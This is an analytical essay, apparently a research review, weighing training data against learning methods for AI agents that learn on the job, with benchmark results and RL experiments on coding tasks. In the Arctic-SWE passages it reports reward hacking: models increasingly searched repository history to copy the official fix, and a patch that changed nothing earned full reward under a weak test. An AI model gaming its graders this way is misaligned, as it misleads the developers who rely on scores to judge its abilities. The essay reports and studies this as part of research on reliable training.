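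A commenter on the essay suggested that companies could make building environments a kind of on-the-job learning. Agents would study where other copies fail with customers, build environments for the missing skills, and train the next model in them. The system might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but it could collect it from tens of thousands of copies at once. The idea is promising for skills that many customers need, such as converting a database without stopping the service, but it would not help much with knowledge that only one company has.

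### Tasks that agents can repeat in parallel

Agents learned to operate ordinary computer programs more slowly than they learned to code, even though it is easy to check, for example, whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel explains this with a condition he calls "grindability". A developer must be able to run many attempts at a task in parallel, each from an identical starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way every time. This is possible with a code repository because a thousand agents can each work on their own copy, whereas Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout on its website.

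GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so each attempt must start from the same state. The comparison means little if one agent's purchase changes the stock that the next agent sees. Developers can build copies of Slack, Gmail and similar services, but Patel says this takes a lot of labour. His other reasons for the slow progress include a shortage of visual training data and the number of tokens that video uses, about a million an hour.

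Newer scores show agents doing well on short tasks, which makes computer use look less backward than his example suggests. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the best system at 90.2%. Epoch AI points out that a near-perfect score on the original 361-task OSWorld would show only that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux. Dong's *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) examined the intermediate steps and found that Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

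OSWorld 2.0 is closer to professional work. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. When *OSWorld2.0* introduced the test in June 2026, the best agent passed 54.8% of the checkpoints on average. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, later listed 69.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Google ran the test itself, used only the offline tasks and reported the best of three runs. Scores are much lower when an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task:

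| Test | What the score counts | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Short tasks completed | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| OSWorld-Pro | Subgoals achieved | Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Average share of checkpoints passed | Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks completed in full | Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% |

Snorkel AI, which helped create OSWorld 2.0, reports in *Computer Use* that the best agents complete almost none of the longest tasks in full. *OSWorld2.0* finds that agents lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives halfway through, guess when they should ask the user, and skip checks, but rarely fail at basic clicking or coding. The same habits would make a software engineer hard to trust with a database schema.

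Builders have also made more of computer use repeatable. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in Mac applications. Each task runs in a container that starts in about 30 seconds, so many can run at once on one server. The results still depended heavily on a library of ready-made recipes for common chores. With the library, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 89.4% of the tasks that matched a recipe. On tasks without one, the software that supplied the recipes no longer had an advantage over plain control by screenshot, mouse and keyboard.

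Patel's example is therefore out of date, but he may still be right about what agents needed in order to improve. He predicted that they would get better at computer use once developers could build good copies of applications, and such copies are a form of data. Scores alone can't show whether such copies caused the improvement, since developers don't publish how they trained the agents. If they did cause it, computer use supports the data view for tasks that somebody can simulate realistically.

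Cases that nobody can replay are harder. Patel mentions building a business and winning a court case, where the result may take months or years and the world will not return to its starting state. In software engineering, writing and testing code easily meet his condition, but the subscription company can only simulate its two years of sales, not rerun them a thousand times with a different schema each time.

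### How much a session can hold

A model learns from far fewer examples within a session than during training. Patel offers a calculation that may help to explain the difference. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and consults them when it processes later ones. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers, each of which stores 2,048 numbers of two bytes per token:

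80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes = 320 KB per token

For training, Patel divides the size of the model's weights by the number of tokens it trained on:

(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The first figure is about 35 million times the second. Patel had raised the same comparison with Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, in the October 2025 interview *AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy broadly agreed. He compared what a model keeps from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and compared the contents of a session to working memory.

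However, the ratio compares storage, not learning. The cache keeps a detailed record of every token, whether or not it matters, while training can discard what is repetitive or trivial. The calculation helps explain why a model can make such precise use of a document it has just read, but it does not show that learning within a session is 35 million times more efficient.

Keeping months of work in a model's context can take much more memory than storing its weights. Some people conclude that models don't need to change their weights after training, because a long enough context could hold all of the six months a new employee might take to become useful. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 1,000 working hours contain about 2 million words. At one token per word, the cache of Llama 3 70B would need about 655 GB to hold them, almost five times the 140 GB of its weights. Video of the same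 hours would need about 330 terabytes. Newer designs can store less, and Patel himself doubts that the network's architecture is the main obstacle.

He also objects that a separate, ever-growing cache for each user would be expensive, and that people get better at a job by drawing general lessons from experience rather than by remembering all of it. His last objection is that anything one copy of a model learned would be unavailable to other copies. This matters a great deal to an AI developer, but less to whether an agent could do an engineer's job at one company.

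Performance over long sessions is a more direct problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that a model may perform worse with a longer context than it was trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into the remark.

The long-context view is still stronger for software engineering than for most jobs. Much of what an engineer learns in six months appears in code reviews, support tickets and chat messages, which a model can read. But her suspicion that customers always end up with two of everything comes from years of cases at several companies, which nobody collected in one place.

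The view that learning methods must improve need not imply a long wait. Patel thinks models will eventually have to put what they learn back into their weights, and he sees several possible methods, such as training a model to imitate a copy of itself that has the whole session in its context. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In 2026 he sketched an early version for the end of 2027, in which an agent works alongside someone for a week and the base model absorbs the lessons if that person approves the work. He credits today's RL with making agents competent enough to gain such experience.

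### Whether varied practice produces fast learners

Patel describes AI companies as betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce a model that can pick up new skills within a session. Slow learning during training would then hardly matter. Mechanize's founders expect learning on the job to emerge this way. Patel agrees that models have become better at learning within a session as RL has grown, but he calls it an open question how far that improvement would go, even if companies spent a trillion dollars on environments.

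Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the AI company SSI, was more doubtful. In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He suspected that companies design training environments to resemble the tests they want to score well on, and that models do better on those tests than in real use as a result.

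Patel saw two responses. Companies could add environments that reward good judgement about a codebase as well as success in programming contests. Or they could ask why a model that excels at contests does not become a more tasteful programmer, and look for a method that makes practice in one environment help in others. Sutskever leaned towards the latter. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and asked whether that student would have a better career than one who did well after 100 hours. Patel expected the second student to do better, and Sutskever agreed.

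Sutskever's comparison assumes that the second student already has some general ability, and he does not explain where it comes from. His better argument is that evolution may have prepared people to see and walk, but it can hardly have prepared them for mathematics or code, and they learn these well too. He infers that people have a better way of learning. He had opinions on what it is but would not discuss them, and SSI had raised $3 billion to pursue its own approach, so outsiders have little to check. His suspicion about tests also fits the data view, because companies could fix that problem by choosing better training environments.

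Karpathy gave a more specific example. Coding agents had been little help when he wrote nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small chatbot from start to finish. He had written his own routine to synchronize eight processors during training, but the agents kept recommending the standard one. He thought they relied too heavily on how people usually write such code. He was using the models of October 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the failure shows that an agent can have extensive programming knowledge and still not adapt to a particular project.

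In a small experiment, Karpathy also rebuilt a 1989 neural network by Yann LeCun that recognises handwritten digits. Applying algorithms from the following 33 years halved its error rate, but further gains required ten times as much training data and more computation. He concluded that data, algorithms and hardware all have to improve together, and that none of them clearly dominates. Recognising digits is much simpler than software engineering, but the experiment changed these factors separately, which comparisons between commercial models rarely allow.

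### Better algorithms as a substitute for data

In a September 2026 essay, Forethought accepts that trained models' skills transfer poorly to new tasks, but is more hopeful than Patel because learning methods transfer well. Besides chess and Go, Forethought points to the transformer, which researchers developed for text but which also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters, yet people can use it to learn string theory. If AI researchers found a learning method that needed few examples, it would probably work far beyond the tasks on which they developed it.

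Forethought also proposes a way to check this. Researchers would develop a method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and test it on very different ones, such as specialised accounting software or old government computer systems. They would keep changing the method until it carried over well. Moving on to most office jobs would then be a smaller step than those the method had already made.

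On this view, data and algorithms are partly interchangeable, because a developer can train a model to the same level of skill by paying for more graded cases or by finding a method that needs fewer. Forethought similarly defines progress in AI software as getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data. It adds that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether data or algorithms caused an improvement.

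Better learning methods and more data can substitute for each other only up to a point. Even an efficient learner needs access to facts that only the company has, and more money can't buy a thousand examples of something that has happened to the company twice.

Forethought expects the remaining data to be quick to collect if employers cooperate. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. To learn skills specific to one role, it would have to shadow the person who does the work. Many companies might refuse, since their private knowledge sets them apart, and AI vendors now win customers by promising never to train on customer data. Forethought thinks exclusive deals could overcome this, because the trained model would work only for the company that supplied the data.

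The argument is weakest in explaining where the better method would come from. Forethought expects developers to scale up present methods until AI systems alone make as much progress in AI research as human researchers alone would. Only then would these systems improve quickly enough to find a learning method as efficient as a person's. Reaching that point depends on today's methods and on data about research, including how to judge which experiments are worth running. Forethought admits that such data is scarce. AI research also includes a lot of software engineering, so the argument depends on present methods solving part of the problem that the new method is supposed to solve.

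An AI research team could match people through speed and numbers while still learning less from each example, and AI companies can watch their own research closely to see where agents fail. But Forethought also expects a new difficulty at that stage. Models learned today's techniques from millions of human-written articles and programs, and no such collection would exist for techniques that AI had just invented.

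In December 2025, Patel called the plan "super implausible", because automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. The commenter who proposed that agents build their own environments answered that the agents need only speed up ordinary research. If learning on the job were otherwise 5 to 15 years away, agents that wrote all the code and helped to interpret experiments might shorten this to one to three years. Greenblatt, too, expects AI to automate AI research fully before it learns as efficiently as the best people. The commenter's reply is convincing only if researchers are held up by coding and analysis. If they are mostly waiting for computing power to run experiments, or for a good idea, faster coding would save much less time.

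## Training experiments that change the data or the method

In his experiment with handwritten digits, Karpathy changed the data and the algorithms one at a time. Since late 2025, several groups have run comparable experiments on coding agents. They trained the same open model more than once and varied either the tasks or the training procedure.

Most of these experiments measure the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people checked by hand, or on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of several hundred. An agent gets the repository and the issue, and its score is the share of attempts that pass the hidden tests.

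### How a wrong test reaches the model

Builders of GitHub environments usually check only that the hidden tests fail on the old code and pass with the fix the project adopted. Zhang and colleagues point out that this check misses tests that reject correct fixes, for example by calling a function by a private name the issue never mentions, and tests that accept wrong ones. One task from the image library Pillow calls for a function to invert black-and-white images, but the only test that determines the reward runs the function without checking its result. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

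Under the GRPO rule, these errors harm the model when the tests reject only some of the good fixes. If the tests reject every reasonable fix, all eight attempts fail, and the task wastes computing power without teaching the model anything false.

Zhang and colleagues give an example from pandas, a library for data analysis. The issue called for a warning when users pass in JSON text directly. It did not specify the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence that the maintainers had written. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two passed because they reproduced the maintainers' sentence, probably from memory of the public code, and four others failed only this test. Training therefore rewarded the model for recalling a sentence and discouraged four fixes that met the issue's requirements.

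To find out how common such errors are, Zhang and colleagues audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public training collection. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined each check in the tests that fail before a fix and must pass after it. If either model flagged a check as possibly unfair, both wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. Of the 2,001 tasks that reached this stage, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix.

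These errors were concentrated in the tasks that looked hardest. In a training set of 512 original tasks, 74% of the tasks the model never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding the missing requirement to the issue increased the model's passes on repaired tasks by an average of 2.1 out of eight attempts. On one task, adding a single sentence increased passes from zero to seven. Failures on training tasks can therefore make a model look less capable than it is.

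The audit may be somewhat too strict. Two of the researchers, who did not know its verdicts, agreed that 33 of 45 flagged checks depended on something that neither the issue nor the repository settled. But labels that human annotators made for another project also show the contrast between never-solved tasks (61%) and sometimes-solved tasks (21%).

Some developers drop tasks that the model never solves. In the 512-task set, this would have removed 40% of the flawed tasks, but only 4% of the flawed tasks' groups with mixed rewards, which are the groups the model can learn from. The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved would have stayed, and they supplied almost a fifth of all groups with mixed rewards.

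Models can also quickly learn to exploit a flaw that is rewarded every time. Many training environments include the repository's full history, which contains the official fix. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* reports that in one run with the history left in place, the share of attempts that searched it rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps.

### The same method with better tasks

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba with 9 billion parameters, on four sets of 512 tasks. They used the same training settings throughout and repeated the training on each set three times with different random seeds. The original and audited sets were about equally difficult for the model before training. The table gives average scores in percent.

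| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before RL) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, with the never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks raised scores more than training on the originals, by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The results of individual runs overlap on each test, but when the two tests are averaged, every run on the audited tasks improved more than every run on the originals. Replacing the tasks that the model never solved did not help on average, as one would expect if most of the harm came from tasks it sometimes solves.

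The gap between the runs on original tasks and the runs on audited tasks opened late in training. On a separate set of 100 problems, the original runs peaked at 52.5% after 30 of the 80 training steps and fell to 48.0% by the end, while the audited runs finished at 53.0%. The late gap matters for the data view because its supporters want to train for far longer than 80 steps. However, the audited tasks had two advantages, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. They gave fewer rewards for the wrong reason, and the model could solve the hard ones.

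The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in AI model fees, far less than the few thousand dollars per task that Mechanize's founders expected developers to pay. But the auditors were much stronger than the model being trained, and a developer training its best model has no stronger one to use as an auditor. However, an auditor can see the official fix, which makes auditing a task easier than solving it.

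Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the opposite error, in which tests accept wrong patches. By a conservative count, about a quarter of the patches that passed the tests in the audited tasks were wrong, so they added 493 tests to 143 of the 512 tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training, but training with them made no detectable difference to SWE-bench scores. Reward on those 143 tasks fell by about 13 points. Regrading patches from the earlier runs with the new tests lowered their reward by about as much, so the model's behaviour had hardly changed. SWE-bench's own tests also accept some wrong patches, so they could miss an improvement.

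Liu and colleagues made a broader change and got a different result. They took 4,889 tasks, each with tests that accepted at least one wrong patch, and had an AI agent strengthen the tests. They then trained the smaller Qwen3.5-4B once with the old tests and once with the new ones. With the stronger tests, the model scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps. With the old tests, it never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues strengthened the tests of only about a quarter of their tasks. However, Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, and they estimate that two runs of the same recipe can differ by about two points.

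Snowflake also compared training on 7,500 tasks that passed its own audit with training on 7,500 that had mostly failed it. The model trained on the passing tasks scored higher at all five checkpoints, by 1.3 to 7.5 points according to Snowflake. An ordinary collection contains both kinds of task, so filtering it would probably improve scores by less.

These studies all start with tasks that people left behind on GitHub, whereas *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates tasks from source code alone. An AI agent picks a working feature in a public codebase, deletes its core and describes what the feature should do. It then writes tests by running the original code and recording the results. The tests must fail twice without the original code and pass four times with it. Other agents look for leaked answers and review attempted solutions for grading mistakes, and a strong model must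 solve the task on some but not all attempts.

This produced 5,545 tasks in 23 programming languages. The group, most of whom work at the Chinese company Xiaomi, used them to train Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5. They repeated the training with smaller random subsets of the tasks, and with about 8,000 tasks that had not been through the cleaning and filtering. In the table below, DeepSWE is an outside benchmark, and the last column shows results on 200 held-out tasks made the same way as the training tasks.

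| Training tasks | DeepSWE (%) | Held-out *CodeMidas* tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6 | 41.3 |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1 | 43.2 |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7 | 44.7 |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1 | 40.2 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that more good tasks help, and that 3,000 good tasks are better than 8,000 unchecked ones. The second conclusion has stronger support. They list a batch size of 32, and their learning curves end after 70 steps. If each step used 32 tasks, a run needed only 32 × 70 = 2,240 tasks, so the runs on 3,000 and 5,545 tasks would not have used up their pools. Those two runs would then have differed only in which tasks they drew, and the gap between their scores would be mostly chance. The run on 1,000 tasks would have repeated each task about twice, so its lower scores could reflect a real shortage of tasks.

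This objection does not apply to the comparison with unfiltered tasks, because both runs would have used similar numbers of tasks, but of different quality. On SWE-bench Pro, however, even the model trained on the full filtered set scored only 0.6 points higher than the one trained on the unfiltered set.

The trained model also improved on tasks that looked different from those it practiced. On ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a whole program from scratch, the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, the score rose from 63.7% to 72.2%. During training, the model began to read more of the codebase before its first edit (40 distinct searches and file reads, up from 27) and to run more kinds of checks after its last edit, although the training didn't directly reward either habit. These results modestly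 support the data view's claim that varied practice produces general skills, although all of these tasks end in a program that a machine can test.

### The same tasks with a better method

Liu and colleagues began their work on *Arctic-SWE* by testing the training method. They chose 160 tasks that Qwen3.5-4B could solve at least once in four attempts and trained it on them repeatedly. With a sound method, the model should end up solving nearly all of them. Two public training recipes, adapted to this model, each raised its solve rate to about 70%. With the first, from Prime-RL, the rate collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. With the second, from SkyRL, it dropped to 36% within two updates and then recovered.

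One cause was that many training frameworks repair a model's malformed commands and run them. If the attempt succeeds, GRPO reinforces the malformed command along with the rest of the attempt. Liu and colleagues put 13 malformed turns through four public frameworks, and most of the turns still ran. One turn gave two values for the same command, first to list files and then to delete a folder, and the frameworks that read this format kept only the deletion.

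Ending such attempts with no reward stopped the collapse, but the model levelled off at around 80%. The remaining problems were in the computing system. To save time, it generated new attempts while the weights were still changing, so some came from an outdated version of the model. The software that generated text also rounded numbers differently from the software that computed the updates, so the two assigned different probabilities to the same tokens. With these faults reduced, the model reached 95.8% after 200 passes and stayed there.

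Liu and colleagues use a simple equation to explain why such faults matter on larger datasets. Suppose the model learns unsolved tasks at a rate g and loses solved ones at a rate d. The share of tasks it can solve, q, stops rising when gains equal losses:

g(1 − q) = dq, so q = g / (g + d)

A model that learns four times as fast as it forgets levels off at 80%, and more tasks of the same kind won't raise that figure. This is more an illustration than a prediction, since the real rates may change with the pool of tasks, but it describes a case in which data cannot make up for a faulty method.

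The same model then trained with the repaired method on all 3,606 tasks in R2E-Gym, another public collection, with their original issues and tests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. This 14.6-point gain is the joint effect of the tasks and the method, because the model that scored 47.4% had not trained on these tasks.

To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers have to compare two methods on the same tasks. Liu and colleagues did this for individual settings, running most versions once. The table shows average scores on SWE-bench Verified over matching checkpoints.

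| Setting in *Arctic-SWE* | Alternative | Score with the setting (%) | Score with the alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for length | Penalty for long inputs and many turns | 51.9 | 45.4 |
| Every token counts equally | Every attempt at a task counts equally, however long | 52.6 | 49.2 |
| High precision for one sensitive set of numbers | Lower precision | 55.8 | 53.6 |
| Advantage not divided by the standard deviation | Divided, as in standard GRPO | 51.9 | 50.2 |
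| Accept attempts up to 8 updates old | Up to 4 updates old | 53.2 | 53.8 |

Only the first two differences are clearly larger than the two-point gap between runs of the same recipe. The length penalty lowered the score the most. It raised the score to 60.0% at update 250, but by update 350 the score had fallen to 20.3%. Because a length penalty changes the reward, one could count this as a problem with the grader rather than the method.

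In a separate run, Liu and colleagues trained the original 4B model on the 7,500 audited tasks, and its score rose from 47.4% to 65.0%. Its three-point lead over the model trained on R2E-Gym doesn't isolate the effect of the data either, because the new pool was twice as large and drew on three collections, and Liu and colleagues also changed three training settings. The model had no lead on SWE-bench Pro. Both models scored 38.3% on the first version, and on the second the model trained on audited tasks scored slightly lower, at 59.7% against 60.5%.

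In the longer run on these tasks, the 4B model's score on SWE-bench Verified peaked after 250 steps and fell by 8.6 points over the next 200. To save effort, the method retires a task once the model solves it on all eight attempts. Liu and colleagues retested the model on the retired tasks and found that its success rate had dropped from about 95% to 85% between steps 350 and 500. A 9B model trained on the same tasks with the same settings stayed at about 97%, so neither the data nor the training settings explain the drop. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to keep old skills while it learns new ones. If so, some of the forgetting that people blame on today's learning methods may disappear in larger models.

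### Tasks that a model makes for itself

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, asked whether a model needs any human-written tasks. They started with a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta, where most of them work, and trained it in two roles. In the first, it explores a repository, introduces a bug and weakens the existing tests so that they no longer catch it. In the second, it is given the broken code and the tests that the first role removed, and has to make those tests pass. Both roles share the same weights, so the bugs change as the model improves.

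The reward for making a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed, and is highest for bugs that are hard but possible to fix. A bug that fails the basic checks gets −1, and one that the model always or never repairs gets −0.8. Other bugs get 1 − 1.8s, so the reward is about 0.78 for a bug the model repairs once in eight attempts and 0.1 for one it repairs half the time.

This training raised the model's scores by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. As with *Arctic-SWE*, those figures compare the model before and after training. The more informative comparison is with a second model trained on the same repositories with the same settings, but with human-written issues and ready-made tests. Wei and colleagues report that the self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training, though they show the margin only in a graph.

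They also tried removing parts of the method. A model that only repaired bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept making new ones, and a model that only made bugs got worse at fixing them. When asked simply for a bug, the model tended to change a single line, such as setting a value to 1 instead of 0, and learned less from the repairs. It did best when told either to remove large pieces of code or to undo past changes from the project's history. Rewarding the model for making bugs of suitable difficulty made almost no difference, perhaps because a single success rate gives little information about what made a bug hard.

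Self-play partly supports each view. It shows that developers may not have to pay people to write each bug-fixing task, which would make the data view's plan cheaper. But the improvement came from a new method of generating practice, which supports the algorithms view. Self-play still depended on human work, because people had written the repositories, their tests and their histories.

The errors Zhang and colleagues found suggest another explanation for the result. In self-play the model sees the tests it has to satisfy, so it can't lose the reward for a correct fix because of a hidden requirement. In the comparison run it worked from written issues, which often leave out something the tests check. Self-play may have done better because its rewards were more accurate, rather than because the model chose its own problems. Repeating the comparison with audited human tasks would help show which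 explanation is right.

### Dividing the credit between data and method

A fair division of credit would need four runs that combine an ordinary and an improved method with ordinary and improved tasks. Two separate projects come close to supplying three of them. *FrogNano* (2026) started from the same 4B model as *Arctic-SWE*, but generated new tasks as training went on, mostly aiming for ones that the model would solve about half the time. Liu and colleagues give these scores on SWE-bench Verified:

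| Method | Existing tasks | Newly generated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *FrogNano* | 48.0–53.4% | 61.5% |
| *Arctic-SWE* | 62.0% | Not tried |

Compared with the top-left result, better tasks add 8 to 14 points and a better method adds 9 to 14. Either change alone reaches about 62%, so a researcher would credit whichever change they made first. The missing run, which would combine both changes, would show whether their gains add up or whether they mostly fix the same weakness. The comparison is rough because the projects used different existing tasks and gave their agents different tools. With tools close to those of *Arctic-SWE*, *FrogNano* scored only 56.4%.

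For short bug fixes, then, data and method can partly replace each other. It is less clear whether this holds for the rest of an engineer's work. Three of the four main studies used models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the median reference solution in *CodeMidas* is 142 lines long. All four studies measured success only by tests, so an agent got no credit for a maintainable design or for asking a customer a good question. The tests are also imperfect. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI audits that found tests rejecting valid solutions in most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail, and that estimated about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken.

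The changes to the method were also small compared with what Patel and Sutskever have in mind. Liu and colleagues say that none of their components is new, and their achievement was to make existing RL work properly. Their best run on unchanged tasks used 43,520 attempts, about a sixth as many as *FrogNano*, but a new employee would be expected to get better at fixing bugs with far fewer. None of these experiments tried a method that learns from a few dozen attempts.

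## Training experiments on new kinds of work and learning on the job

The experiments on GitHub tasks left open whether a model can do kinds of work it has never practised. Varied practice should carry over to such work if the data view is right, but should help only with tasks close to the training tasks if the algorithms view is right. Researchers can check this by training a model on some kinds of work and testing it on others.

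### From bug fixing to other tasks

In February 2025, before the self-play method, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues reported an encouraging result in *SWE-RL*. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on bug-fixing requests from GitHub. They scored each correctly formatted answer from 0 to 1 by how closely the text of its patch matched the patch the project had adopted, rather than by running tests. Badly formatted answers scored −1. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, which also required it to find the relevant files and write tests, though it had practised neither.

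The group then tested the model on five other kinds of task. For comparison, they trained the same starting model to imitate worked solutions built from the same pull requests. They mixed these solutions with general coding and dialogue data. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (writing single functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
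| BigCodeBench-Hard (using libraries), from instructions | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, from partial code | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval (working out a program's input) | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval (working out a program's output) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, answer in the requested format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, other answer formats also accepted | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
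| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Wei and colleagues describe improvements on all five kinds of task, but the scores for using libraries did not change. Most of the improvement in mathematics came from following the requested answer format, since the gain shrinks from 10.5 points to 2.8 when the scoring accepts other formats. Their claim that imitation made the model worse on average also depends on how strictly mathematics is scored. Imitation lowered the average across the five kinds of task by 1.3 points with strict scoring and raised it by 0.7 with lenient scoring.

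Both kinds of training helped most with working out what a program does, which is close to debugging. The experiment is good evidence that practice at fixing bugs improves reasoning about code, but weaker evidence of any wider benefit. Bug fixing was the only training task, so the experiment could not test whether adding other kinds of task helps.

### Training in one environment and testing in another

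Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small Qwen models in one of five simulated environments and tested them in the other four. The models shopped on a mock website, answered questions with a search engine, crafted items in a text version of Minecraft, did household chores or moved around a grid world. None of the tasks involved programming.

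Training raised scores in the practised environment by 15 to 79 points. In unfamiliar environments, the average gain was only 3.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model, less than a tenth of the average gain in practised environments. Individual results varied widely. Practice at answering questions with a search engine raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because writing precise queries and picking facts out of long results help in both tasks. Practice in the grid world instead lowered the shopping score to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list.

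*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, by Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026), reports that training a model in one environment lowered its scores in unfamiliar ones far more often than it raised them. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments: online shopping, household chores, a simulated science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They used two starting versions of the model and repeated each run three times. Scores fell in 16 of the 18 combinations of starting version, training environment and unfamiliar test environment. For example, training one version on Sokoban cut its success rate at shopping from 34.4% to 15.0%.

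The two studies may disagree partly because their models started with different training. Both of Meta's versions had already practised shopping, and one had also been trained on examples from the household and laboratory environments. Meta's experiment therefore measures how much a model forgets skills it has already practised, as well as how much its new skills transfer.

Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved other skills better than the household simulator did, so realism did not explain which training environments did the least damage. Liu and colleagues at Meta suggest that the damage depends on how much the agent has to read at each step and how long a plan it needs. They tested the first property by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw. This raised the Sokoban-trained version's shopping score from 15.0% to 24.8%, still below its original 34.4%.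 The result supports the data view's claim that variety discourages narrow habits, and adding such details takes very little extra work. The group had only four environments, however, and calls its evidence about the two properties indicative, not conclusive.

Surge AI, a company that makes training data and environments, reports more transfer. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer support department at an online computer parts shop. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, once through 1,000 tasks there. Its pass rate on new tasks in the same department rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The model also improved by 7.4% on an outside test of retail customer service, 4.5% on a test of calling software functions, and 6.8% on Tool Decathlon, a set of long tasks across 32 applications.

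Retail customer service is close to what the model had practised. Tool Decathlon is less similar, although it also depends on choosing the right tools and using them in the right order. Mehta and colleagues credit the quality, diversity and realism of their environment for this transfer, but they did not train the model in a cruder environment for comparison. The model's larger size could also explain why its skills carried over better than those of the small models.

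### Several kinds of work in one model

Xi and colleagues also trained their 7-billion-parameter model in two environments, one after the other, and it usually kept what it had learned in the first. After learning to shop and then to craft items, it scored 86.3 at shopping, down from 86.5, and slightly higher at crafting than a model trained only on crafting. After five environments in turn, it did about as well as a model trained on all five mixed together. This supports the data view, because developers can add environments without the model losing most of what it learned in earlier ones.

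But training in more environments did not always help with unfamiliar work. A model trained only on crafting scored 38.3 at shopping, and further training in the grid world lowered that score to 23.0. Developers therefore need to know which kinds of training complement each other.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method that compares how practice in each domain changes the model's weights during training. It gives more practice in domains whose updates push the weights in much the same direction as updates from the others. The comparison uses the training updates themselves, so it requires no extra attempts or tests. This is an improvement in method meant to get more out of the same data.

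Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a commercial-scale RL run in which 68% of the tasks were coding. The rest were visual design (13%), general tool use (12%), cybersecurity (4%) and following instructions in context (3%). Each update used about 25,000 attempts, and RL for the larger of two models cost $2.6 million. That model's score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and its scores on office workflows and visual design also rose. But the training mix included all these kinds of work, and Xiaomi did not compare the run with one that had the same number of tasks from fewer domains.

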